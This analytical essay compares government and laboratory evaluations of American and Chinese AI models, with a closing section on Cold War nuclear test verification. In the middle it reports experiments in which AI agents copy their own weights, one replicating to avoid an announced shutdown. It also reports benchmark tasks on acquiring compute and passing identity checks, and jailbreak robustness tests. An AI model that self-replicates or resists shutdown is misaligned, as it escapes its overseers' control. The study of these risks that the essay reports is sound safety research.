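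People from friendly countries also disagreed when they used the same guide. A French annotator thought one answer was detailed enough to help a wrongdoer, while an English annotator thought a similar answer was not. Canada translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and norms that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has expired in Canada, so the request was no longer improper there. Vij and colleagues found that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the models' answers. The annotators' standards therefore caused a minority, but their share would surely be larger on a subject like Taiwan.

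### Agents and a wrong file name

The third exercise, which the network published in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. In the first, Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, using one closed and one open-weight model, while France and South Korea ran variations with other models and settings. In the second, the UK led tests of hacking skill on two openly released models, labeled E and F. It ran them with Australia and the EU's AI Office, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyze them. The United States was again absent, although the testers used CAISI's version of the Cybench benchmark.

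The fraud and leak tests showed that a weak agent can look safe. One of the two models scored eight points better on the leak tasks in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team doubted that it was more careful in Farsi, because agents working in that language failed to use their tools much more frequently. As a result, they often began a harmful task without finishing it. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

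In the hacking strand, the testers checked that their setups gave consistent results and then varied one setting at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the prompt made little difference. Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million added almost no successes, because one model usually stopped early and the other wasted its extra tokens. Seah and colleagues correctly warned that this might not hold for stronger models. UK AISI later reported, from work with the security firm Irregular, that testers need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do, so a budget that the members agreed on in 2025 would have been a bad standard for 2026.

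Reading the transcripts also exposed faults in InterCode, a public benchmark of 79 hacking problems. The instructions for one task gave the wrong name for a file ("encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py"), which made four of ten attempts fail. In another task, the agent could not download a file it needed, and both models failed all ten attempts. Signs of such environment problems appeared in 40% of F's failed attempts and 13% of E's. The tasks were usually still solvable another way, but the scores may have been too low. Nobody outside CAISI could have found such mistakes in a private test like PortBench.

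The published results contain a contradiction about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. According to the detailed analysis, Model E got worse at high temperatures and Model F was hardly affected, but the summary of key findings reverses the two models. The labels are probably swapped in the summary, since E's average score on InterCode fell by 39% between the lowest and highest settings. If the network had named the models, an outsider could use the public weights to check this in a few days.

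### Agreed methods, without China

In February 2026 the network published a list of practices its members agreed on and questions that remained open (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*). In July, members of the network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Much of it deals with the problems from the earlier exercises.

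Under the guidance, testers should score every model's answers by the same criteria, but they may prompt models differently if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. They should divide the questions into a few for exploration, a larger set for improving the prompt and a final set that they don't look at until the end. Otherwise a tester could keep adjusting the prompt until it happened to suit the questions that determine the published score.

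NAAIMES also tells testers to record who hosted the model and at what precision it ran. Testers should compare early results with the developer's published scores, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and investigate large differences. They should keep full logs, including those from the automatic judge. The guidance also recommends preregistration, in which testers write down and approve the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start working with the model.

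These rules would have prevented several of the disputes about DeepSeek's scores, but the document covers only automated tests of what a model can do. It leaves out agents, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't address the arguments over hijacking, refusals and the size of America's lead. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Two members, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), had already run a joint test of how agents handle sensitive data when nobody is attacking them.

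China is outside this official work, so the network has tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese without a Chinese institute. Scientists do meet outside the network. Xudong Pan of Fudan University in Shanghai was on the program committee of the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an unofficial conference held in the same city that month. A Chinese laboratory can also download and follow the network's guidance, but it had no say in the rules, and a Chinese tester who disagrees with one cannot take part in the meeting where members might change it.

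### Kimi K3, one week after its launch

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and said it would release the weights by July 27. Between those dates, the institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only hacking. They used ExploitBench, the public test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine that CAISI had already used on GLM-5.2, and The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network. Some of the figures below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which gives them more exactly.

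| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Average of the leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome in the test, means the attacker can run any program on the target. The gap is far too large to be due to chance. If Kimi K3 had even a 7% chance of success on each task, it would probably have succeeded at least once in 41. The two institutes tested the American models with their hosts' filters off, so the figures measure what those models can do without filters. The public versions would block much of this work.

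The step counts are harder to interpret. TechInformed explains that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialized knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half the work. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten. That one success shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but it is weak evidence of how reliably, because it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The four models that had completed the attack in earlier tests were all closed, and Moonshot was about to publish Kimi K3's weights.

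UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path to the goal that was put there deliberately. This conclusion matters more to a security manager than the gap with the American models, because an attacker who can break into a poorly defended company with Kimi K3 doesn't need a better model.

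### What the early test could not cover

CAISI had run DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on servers it controlled. Kimi K3's weights were not yet available, so the two institutes almost certainly used a hosted service, perhaps Moonshot's own. They write that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" limited them to a selection of tests, but they don't name the host or explain the problem. One likely reason is that neither institute wanted a host to see its private tests.

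The hosting also affects what the safeguard result means. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. If Moonshot was the host, any filters it was running also failed to stop these attempts, so the finding applies to Moonshot's product as well as to the model's training. However, the institutes do not report checking their setup against Moonshot's published scores, a step their network's guidance had just recommended.

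The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based only on its ExploitBench result. CAISI converts that result to another scale, using the item response method from its DeepSeek evaluation, and plots it on a chart with other models. The estimate doesn't measure other skills, such as cryptography or reverse engineering, and it excludes the results from The Last Ones. The other models had taken more tests in more areas. UK AISI and CAISI disclose this and give Kimi K3 a wider margin of error, but that margin can't show whether its other skills are better or worse than its ExploitBench result suggests.

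The institutes give GLM-5.2 an ExploitBench score three points higher than CAISI's own report did six days earlier, and they do not explain the change. The new figure matches the one Z.ai published in August, so the company may have copied the institutes' figure, or both may have taken it from the same source. Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by eight points, which is more than this discrepancy, so the order of the two models is probably right.

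Most of these limits should have disappeared once Moonshot released the weights. UK AISI wrote in July that after the release it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, which would mean using both its 70 narrow tasks and its simulated networks. By October 26, 2026, it had listed no post about such a test. The two institutes updated their joint assessment on August 12, but it still describes the weights as forthcoming and gives the hosting setup as the reason for the limited tests.

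Other laboratories can now rerun the ExploitBench part, though they need a lot of hardware. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. Moonshot's license lets anyone use and modify the model, but some companies that sell access must sign a separate agreement, and some large products must carry Moonshot's branding. These conditions are commercial, unlike the security review in Z.ai's license for GLM-5.3.

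### How Lutnick and the press used the result

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the findings in a post, which a repost on Damus quotes. He wrote that Kimi K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models" and added his own explanation, that the United States leads because it has the greatest innovators in the world. This is milder than his 2025 statement about "adversary AI". Kimi K3 is behind in hacking, the only ability the assessment covers, but a reader of the post would take the claim to be about AI in general. Lutnick also called it CAISI's report, leaving out the British, and the quoted part of the post does not mention that Kimi K3 had beaten the previous best open model or had completed a simulated attack.

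The Decoder also used these scores to support an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable, which means training its own model on Fable's outputs. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those outputs would see few examples of such work. That could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but poorly on exploits. The theory is plausible, but the scores would show the same pattern if Moonshot had put less effort into exploit training. GLM-5.2 also failed to achieve code execution on any task. Choosing between the explanations would require evidence about Moonshot's training data.

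### Two allies and an absent developer

UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with one set of scores. They had to agree on the tests and the wording, which they didn't have to do for GLM-5.2 because they published separately. But readers can't check one institute's results against the other's, as they could with GLM-5.2.

The two allies chose the question, ran the tests and wrote the conclusions about a Chinese company's model, and nobody from China took part. By Karl and colleagues' definition of joint fact-finding, this was a one-sided test. The 2024 exercise came closer to joint fact-finding in one respect, because the American government helped to test an American model and could object to a mistake before publication. France was in the same position when the network tested a model from Mistral, a French company.

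Taking part in the 2024 joint test helped Singapore find an error. Its first GSM8K score understated Llama's ability by about six points, which the three teams discovered by comparing logs. A Chinese laboratory outside the joint tests that ran Kimi K3 on ExploitBench and got 38% would face a gap of the same size. It could repeat the run with other settings and guess at the cause, but it would need the logs from London or Washington to be certain.

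## Chinese scientists' tests of American models

In December 2024, nine months before CAISI published its first test of DeepSeek, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that an American model and a Chinese one could each copy itself. They had run the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Their paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai et al., 2024), called self-replication an early signal of rogue AI and urged governments to cooperate on controlling it.

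Both models were free to download, so any laboratory with the hardware could have checked the claim. No other laboratory appears to have published a rerun. British, American and other Chinese scientists instead built their own tests, and their definitions of self-replication differed.

### What the Fudan team tested

Pan and colleagues count a self-replication as successful if a running AI system, without human help, creates a separate one that works the same way and keeps running afterwards. They define an AI system as the model's weights together with a scaffold that lets the model run commands on a computer. They told each agent to replicate itself on the local device, did not intervene, and checked at the end whether a second model and a second agent program were running.

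Qwen copied itself in nine of ten trials and Llama in five of ten. Neither ever refused. With so few trials, the exact 95% confidence intervals run from 19% to 81% for Llama and from 55% to almost 100% for Qwen. If the two models were equally good at the task, chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in seven. The study is therefore good evidence that both models could copy themselves, but weak evidence that the Chinese model was better at it than the American one.

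The researchers had removed many of the obstacles that an escaping AI would face. The agent started in a folder that held its own weights, its scaffold's code and the scripts for starting both, on a machine with room for two copies. In the main experiment, the copy ran on the same machine. In earlier runs, with the weights rounded to four bits, an agent had also copied itself to a second machine over a local network. The agent still had to identify its own components and work out how to start them, which sometimes took more than 30 steps. Llama failed to do this in three trials because it did not account for the copy needing its own model, and it sometimes started a dummy server in place of one. Another trial failed when the agent shut down its own model over a possible conflict with the copy.

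This experiment requires open weights. An agent built on a closed model can copy its scaffold, but the copy still relies on the developer's servers and stops working if the developer turns them off. OpenAI and Google had tested their own closed models on related tasks and reported the lowest level of risk. Pan and colleagues answered that Llama and Qwen ranked well below those models on public leaderboards and could already copy themselves. This is a reasonable argument that the closed models could do the same, since a stronger model could presumably start a second copy of a program too, but a weaker argument that they would, because a developer can train a model to refuse.

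The paper also describes an agent that avoided being shut down, but the researchers had written much of that behavior themselves. They added code that detected a shutdown signal and told the agent to replicate before it was killed. The paper names a signal that Linux programs can't intercept, so the team presumably used a different one.

### Thirty-two models and a new machine

The Fudan group made the task harder in March 2025. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 open-weight models. Fifteen were Chinese, nine were American (from Meta, Google and Microsoft), and the rest came from France and the United Arab Emirates. The agent now had to log in to a server with a password the researchers supplied, obtain a new container (an isolated software environment that behaves like a separate computer),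 move its weights and code there, install what was missing and start the copy.

Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials. Mistral's largest model and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters succeeded in 70% of trials, and a Qwen model small enough to run on a good personal computer succeeded in 30%. More capable models tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of 0.69 between success rate and average score on a public benchmark.

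The count of eleven depends on the number of trials. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so some of the other 21 models might have succeeded with more trials. The paper's abstract and results give eleven successful systems, but its discussion gives nine. The results of every trial for each model would show which figure is right.

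Anyone rerunning the test would also want to know the numerical precision at which the models ran. The new container had one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The larger models must therefore have been quantized, or stored at lower precision, unless part of the model sat in slower memory. A file name in one published example shows that the Mistral model was quantized. Quantization makes the result slightly more worrying, because a smaller copy is easier to move.

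One of the extra scenarios left out the instruction to replicate. The researchers gave an agent built on Qwen2.5 72B a file announcing that an upgrade would permanently shut it down, and asked it to keep the system running during the upgrade. It copied itself to another machine. Pan and colleagues regard this as spontaneous replication caused by a conflict between the agent's goal and the operator's. But the agent had been told to keep the system running, and making a second copy is an obvious way to do that. The example would be stronger if the agent had copied itself during a task unrelated to staying online.

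Pan and colleagues also complain that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not publish enough about their scaffolds for outsiders to repeat their tests. Critics of CAISI have made a similar complaint about its private benchmarks. The Fudan group described its own scaffold in detail and said it was releasing it, so OpenAI could rerun Fudan's test, but not vice versa.

### Later tests with other definitions

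An American group came closest to replying directly. In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) cite both Fudan papers and object that earlier experiments often leave out persistence, meaning whether the copy survives, and are hard for others to build on. They released a new benchmark of five tasks. Eight models, seven American and one Chinese, together completed 26 of a possible 40 tasks. The Chinese model, GLM-4.5, completed all five, as did two of Google's models.

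By Fudan's definition, most of these models did not replicate. *SOCK* tests whether an agent can copy its code or start a background process, and one task only requires duplicating the agent's program in the same folder. Seven of the eight models were closed, so their copies would still have depended on the developers' servers. The overall score also counts speed and stealth, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which passed two tasks, tied for first place with a model that passed all five.

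The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses a benchmark called RepliBench, which has separate tasks for obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, copying a model onto a machine and keeping access to it. They include getting past the identity checks that financial services require and buying time on a cloud computer. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time; by summer 2025, two models had passed 60%.

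| Test | What the agent had to copy | Who supplied the machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Weights and scaffold | The researchers | Qwen 9 of 10, Llama 5 of 10 |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Weights and scaffold | The researchers, behind a login | 11 of 32 models at least once |
| Raizada and colleagues | The agent's program, or a process | The researchers | 26 of 40 tasks |
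| UK AI Security Institute | Varies, with each step tested separately | In some tasks, the agent had to obtain it | Best model rose from under 5% to over 60% |

RepliBench, from the UK AI Security Institute, found that the best models of 2025 were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto a machine and stay there. Fudan's much weaker models had managed the copying, probably because the target machine posed few obstacles and the files the agent needed were at hand. The institute withholds details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which makes this explanation harder for the Fudan group to check.

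The UK AI Security Institute defines self-replication as something a model does without an explicit prompt. By late 2025 it had seen no evidence of this, and it thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. Fudan's 14 successes in 2024 show an ability that self-replication would need, but none counts as self-replication under this definition. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) instead gives agents a realistic job, such as balancing the load on a group of servers, and checks whether they decide on their own to copy themselves. This test is closer to the Institute's definition, though a good human operator might also start another copy when the servers are busy.

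Whether Llama and Qwen crossed a red line therefore depends mostly on where the line is. Pan and colleagues quote a statement by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others that no AI system should be able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Fudan's agents had no assistance, but they did have approval, because the researchers told them to copy themselves. One can argue that an agent able to copy itself on command could also do so without a command, which would put it over the line, or that a program that copies itself at its operator's request has not escaped anyone's control. OpenAI set a higher bar at the time. Its "critical" level included a model that could profitably survive and replicate in the wild with minimal instruction, whereas Fudan's agents did not have to earn money or hide from anyone.

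None of the later tests contradicts Fudan's report of what Llama and Qwen did. That may be why nobody has rerun the experiment, although a rerun would still be useful for estimating the success rates, which are based on few trials.

### No model in Shanghai's red zone

A second group in the same city, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, evaluated the same two models and was much less alarmed. The laboratory is a research institute that also develops the InternLM models, three of which Fudan had tested. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published in July 2025, covers 18 models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. It sorts models into three zones for each risk. Models in the green zone are fit for routine use with monitoring, while those in the yellow zone need stronger protections and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer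 should stop development or deployment until the risk is under control.

Shanghai AI Lab put no model in the red zone for any risk. For self-replication, it rated most models green and several reasoning models yellow. The lab reserves its red line for outcomes it considers intolerable and sets a lower yellow line as an early warning. The Fudan team counted any successful copy as crossing the red line. Because of these different definitions, two Chinese institutions with access to identical weights gave opposite answers on whether a model had crossed the red line, so rivalry between countries does not explain the disagreement.

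The other results also did not divide by nationality. All 18 models were green for hacking and for uncontrolled AI research. Most were yellow for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models in biology and chemistry. It found that newer models scored gradually worse on safety in hacking, persuasion and collusion between agents. Nine of the models were American, eight Chinese and one French. Four of the American models were open-weight Llamas, and the other five were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

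The laboratory ran some of its tests in Inspect, the British software that CAISI later used on GLM-5.2. Scientists in London, Washington and Shanghai have therefore used the same testing software without any agreement between their governments. This makes their work easier to compare, though each group still chooses its own tasks and settings.

### The February 2026 scores

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the laboratory's report with 13 newer models, eight Chinese and five American. Six of the Chinese models and one American model, Google's Gemma-3-27B, had open weights. The other American models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, were closed. The main hacking and persuasion results cover ten of the 13 models and leave out Gemma, so every American score in the table below comes from a closed model.

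| Model | Country | Weights | Hacking score (0 to 1) | Changed another model's opinion | Manipulated a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | Closed | 0.335 | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | US | Closed | 0.280 | 82.6% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-max | China | Closed | 0.190 | 95.5% | 87.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | China | Closed | 0.170 | 82.2% | 94.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | China | Open | 0.166 | 97.1% | 83.6% |
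| Gemini 3 Pro | US | Closed | 0.161 | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | China | Open | 0.153 | 95.3% | 68.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | China | Open | 0.075 | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Kimi K2 (0905) | China | Open | 0.063 | 89.0% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4 | US | Closed | 0.012 | 92.2% | 79.2% |

The laboratory treats these abilities as risks, so a higher score is worse in every column. Its two highest hacking scores belong to American models. CAISI tested other models on other tasks and also found that the best American models were ahead in hacking. The two sides therefore agree on which country's best models are better at hacking, though the Commerce Secretary presented CAISI's result as American dominance and the Shanghai laboratory treats the same kind of result as a danger.

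The hacking score comes from PACEbench, a set of 32 simulated environments of four kinds. Some have a single machine with a known flaw. Others mix vulnerable and harmless machines, require the agent to move from one machine to the next, or protect the target with a firewall. The agent gets up to five attempts at each environment. The score is a weighted average, with 20% for single machines, 30% each for mixed and chained ones, and 20% for protected ones.

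Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, but their table gives Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax each a score of 0.333 on the protected machines, or one target out of three. The total scores include that credit. Without it, Claude would fall from 0.335 to about 0.27 and GPT-5.2 from 0.280 to about 0.21, barely ahead of Qwen3-max at 0.190. MiniMax's score would fall by nearly half. The top three would stay in the same order, but the size of the American lead depends a good deal on whether the text or the table is right.

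The other scores don't match the published formula either. The formula counts each of seven mixed environments as a success or a failure, so every score should be a multiple of 1/7, or about 0.14. The actual scores are 0.05, 0.16, 0.21, 0.26 and 0.37, which fit multiples of 1/19. The scores for chained attacks fit multiples of 1/15 instead of 1/5. The laboratory apparently gave partial credit, perhaps for each machine an agent broke into. That would be sensible, but another laboratory following the formula would get different scores from the same runs.

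Grok 4's result is also odd. It broke into one of the 17 single machines, while Seed-OSS, a much smaller model, broke into five. Liu and colleagues name Seed-OSS as the worst performer, although both Kimi and Grok have lower scores in their table. Grok may have refused, a filter may have stopped it, or the scaffold may not have suited it. A tester with the weights could rule out a filter, which is hard to do with access only to the hosted service.

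None of the ten models completed the longest attack, which ran across two connected networks. That finding is out of date. By July 2026, the best closed American models had completed UK AISI's 32-step network attack in most of their attempts, and Kimi K3 had completed it once.

The persuasion tests show no clear national pattern. In one, each model tried to change the opinion of another AI model, and the American models succeeded 93% of the time on average, compared with 92% for the Chinese ones. In the other, models tried to manipulate a vote, and the American models averaged 79% and the Chinese ones 83%. Models from the same country differed far more. ByteDance's Doubao was the most effective at manipulating votes and GPT-5.2 the least. Because the models were tested on other models, the results don't show how well any of the ten would persuade people.

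In a different experiment, which required weights that the team could retrain, Liu and colleagues trained Gemma and three Chinese open models on data with mistakes in mathematics, computer code and medical advice. All four models, American and Chinese, became more dishonest on unrelated questions, and another laboratory could check this on each of them. When only 1% of the training data was bad medical advice, dishonesty still rose by about 30 percentage points in one Qwen model and 24 in Seed-OSS.

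### A Beijing ranking with Claude at the top

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and its partners tested American and Chinese models on a wider range of risks. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on questions in 94 categories, from privacy and hate speech to laboratory safety and loss of control, then repeated tests with five kinds of jailbreak. Their overall ranking covers 18 of the models.

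Anthropic's Claude models tested safest. The DeepSeek and GPT models were as safe or nearly so, and the Gemini and Llama models were less safe under attack. Llama had seemed robust to direct questions, but jailbreaks raised its failure rate several times, and in some cases by orders of magnitude. Some Claude models failed less often under attack than without it.

Tong and colleagues also criticized a Chinese model. They found that Speciale, a version of V3.2 that DeepSeek had tuned for long reasoning, was more vulnerable than the ordinary version on several measures. They interpret this as evidence that developers trade safety for performance.

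A Beijing institute ranked an American company first, which it would not have done if it wanted to flatter Chinese industry. Results that go against a tester's presumed interest deserve more trust than those that suit it, including CAISI's statement that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release. Such results are evidence that the tester did not simply choose the winner, but the test may still measure the wrong thing.

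Claude's place in the ranking, for example, may reflect filters around the model rather than its weights. Tong and colleagues distinguish "soft" defenses, which rely on intercepting suspicious input, from "hard" defenses, which stay consistent while the model writes its answer, and they put Claude in the second group. But a tester outside Anthropic can't easily tell a refusal by Claude from a block by a filter, and in *CyberDualEval* nearly all refusals by closed American models came from filters. The Beijing ranking is therefore probably a fair guide to which product is safer to use, but not to which company trains its models best.

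The Beijing ranking, which placed DeepSeek close to GPT, also seems to conflict with CAISI's 2025 report, in which a jailbroken DeepSeek model answered 94% of malicious requests and the American models 8%. Both results may be right. CAISI tested earlier DeepSeek models with one jailbreaking technique and overtly malicious requests, while the Beijing ranking combines 20 broad areas of safety, including many ordinary ones in which almost every model does well. Tong and colleagues have published their benchmark, so CAISI could run it on DeepSeek's weights to find out how much of the difference comes from the questions. The Beijing institute can't run CAISI's questions, because they are private.

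Concordia AI, the Beijing safety consultancy that co-wrote the three-zone risk framework with the Shanghai laboratory, tracks the same subject over time. It published the first report from its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in November 2025 and moved the platform to version 2.0 in July 2026. Regular reports can show whether a company's new models are safer than its old ones, as long as the tests stay comparable between editions.

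### What Chinese testers cannot reach

CAISI can study a Chinese model more closely than any Chinese laboratory can study GPT or Claude, because it runs the Chinese weights on its own servers. American developers can also switch off their models' filters for CAISI's hacking tests. Chinese testers do not have the weights of GPT or Claude and, as far as is known, do not get versions without filters. They mostly have to use the public services, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer in mainland China. A tester there may have to go through a foreign partner or a reseller, and readers then have to trust that the reseller passed the questions to the right model.

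If a filter blocks an attack, the agent fails the task, so the American model looks less capable than it is. In a safety test, the same block counts as a refusal, so the model also looks safer than its weights alone would be. Chinese testers may therefore underestimate American models' hacking ability and credit the models with safety that comes partly from the filters. CAISI's capability tests avoid this problem because the filters are off, but CAISI left the American models' filters on in its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2.

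When a Chinese laboratory tests GPT or Claude with private questions, an American company receives those questions. CAISI can keep its own questions private because it can run open-weight Chinese models itself. Chinese scientists therefore have a reason to use public benchmarks, or to keep their most sensitive questions for models they can run themselves.

The scientists also can't be sure of repeating their own work. The Shanghai reports follow good practice by naming exact versions, such as GPT-5.2 of December 11, 2025, but OpenAI decides how long that version stays available. The Fudan study's Llama results don't have this problem because Llama is an open-weight model.

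Some of the inequality comes from the Chinese testers' own choices. Liu and colleagues accepted models until January 31, 2026, but Gemma was the only open American model they tested. They did not include OpenAI's gpt-oss, which CAISI had tested by September 2025. In August 2026, after all the Chinese reports described here, Meta released another open American model, Muse Glimmer, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026).

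American companies still keep their strongest models closed, so a Chinese laboratory that tested gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer would learn little about the models that worry it most. But it could defend its results in detail. If OpenAI or Meta objected to a score, the laboratory could publish its settings and ask the company to repeat the test on the same weights.

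## How American and Soviet scientists came to measure the same explosions

In the 1980s, the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of testing nuclear weapons larger than a treaty allowed. It relied on measurements American agencies had made from far away, and the Soviet government rejected the accusation. In 1988, specialists from both countries jointly measured one explosion in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan. Two years later, both governments ratified the treaty.

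Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev had signed this treaty, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it at the time, but both said they were complying. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe the dispute that followed as a misuse of technical arguments for political ends. Neither writer was neutral. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that wanted a complete test ban. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report to Congress that the Reagan administration attacked.

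### From ground motion to kilotons

An underground explosion sends out P waves, compression waves that travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air. A seismologist thousands of kilometers away measures the largest amplitude A in the first seconds of the recording, in nanometers, and the period T of the wave, in seconds. The magnitude is

M = log(A/T) + C,

where C corrects for distance. After averaging many stations, the seismologist converts the magnitude into a yield Y, in kilotons, with a second formula:

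M = a + b log Y.

The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield. American agencies knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada and of French tests in the Sahara, but not of Soviet tests.

The rock under Nevada made this a serious problem. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the rock deep under the test site is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the seismic energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits seismic waves well. Evernden and Marsh (1987) likewise trace the larger P waves from Soviet tests to differences in the Earth's crust and upper mantle.

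Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote a formula for each site:

Semipalatinsk: M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Nevada: M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

The first formula gives a 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or 6.08. An analyst who puts 6.08 into the Nevada formula gets log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, or a yield of about 470 kilotons, so a legal test would appear to be about three times the limit. To avoid this error, the analyst first has to subtract a "bias correction" from the magnitude, in this case 0.4.

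American seismologists had known about the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island, where the rock also transmits waves well. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

### How a cautious correction led to an accusation

The limit took effect in 1976, and the US Air Force office that monitors foreign tests soon reported Soviet explosions well above it. The Carter administration protested in private. In 1977 the office's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction, but van der Vink and Paine report that it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to make sure it didn't underestimate Soviet tests. With half the correction, the 150-kiloton test in the example above would still be estimated at about 265 kilotons.

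The panel's choice was reasonable for an agency that mainly feared missing a violation, but it made false alarms likely. From 1981, the executive branch treated the resulting estimates as evidence of "likely" Soviet violations.

The Office of Technology Assessment published yield estimates for the six largest explosions at Semipalatinsk from 1976 to 1986, using a correction of 0.35. The estimates from P waves alone ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153. Adding surface-wave data, where available, lowered the average to 150. With half the correction, all six P-wave estimates would have been above 200.

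With a correction below 0.35, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests seemed to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, but the same method put about as many American tests above it. If a country tests close to a limit, ordinary measurement error will push some estimates over it. Statistical studies by Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit. Livermore had little reason to favor the Soviet Union, since its own work depended on nuclear testing.

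Officials also misinterpreted the random error. The government described its estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a test estimated at 150 might therefore be 300. Van der Vink and Paine answer that a 300-kiloton test would have less than a 1-in-40 chance of being estimated at 150 or below, and about the same chance of being estimated at over 600, so a government planning to cheat could not rely on getting a low estimate.

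Seismologists could reduce the random error by combining estimates from different kinds of waves. Three independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, are together accurate to a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. But averaging doesn't remove an error caused by the rock under the test site. To correct that error, American seismologists needed to know the actual yields of some Soviet explosions.

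Under the 1974 treaty, each country was to give the other the yields of two tests in each geologically distinct testing area once the treaty was ratified. The United States withheld ratification partly because it doubted its yield estimates, and so it did not get the data that would have improved them. The two governments did not exchange data until June 1988.

### Seismic stations without the American government

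In May 1986, the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to do some of this work themselves. American scientists could set up three seismic stations within 125 miles of the Semipalatinsk site. Soviet scientists could set up three at a similar distance from the Nevada site, on land that the US government did not own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts*.

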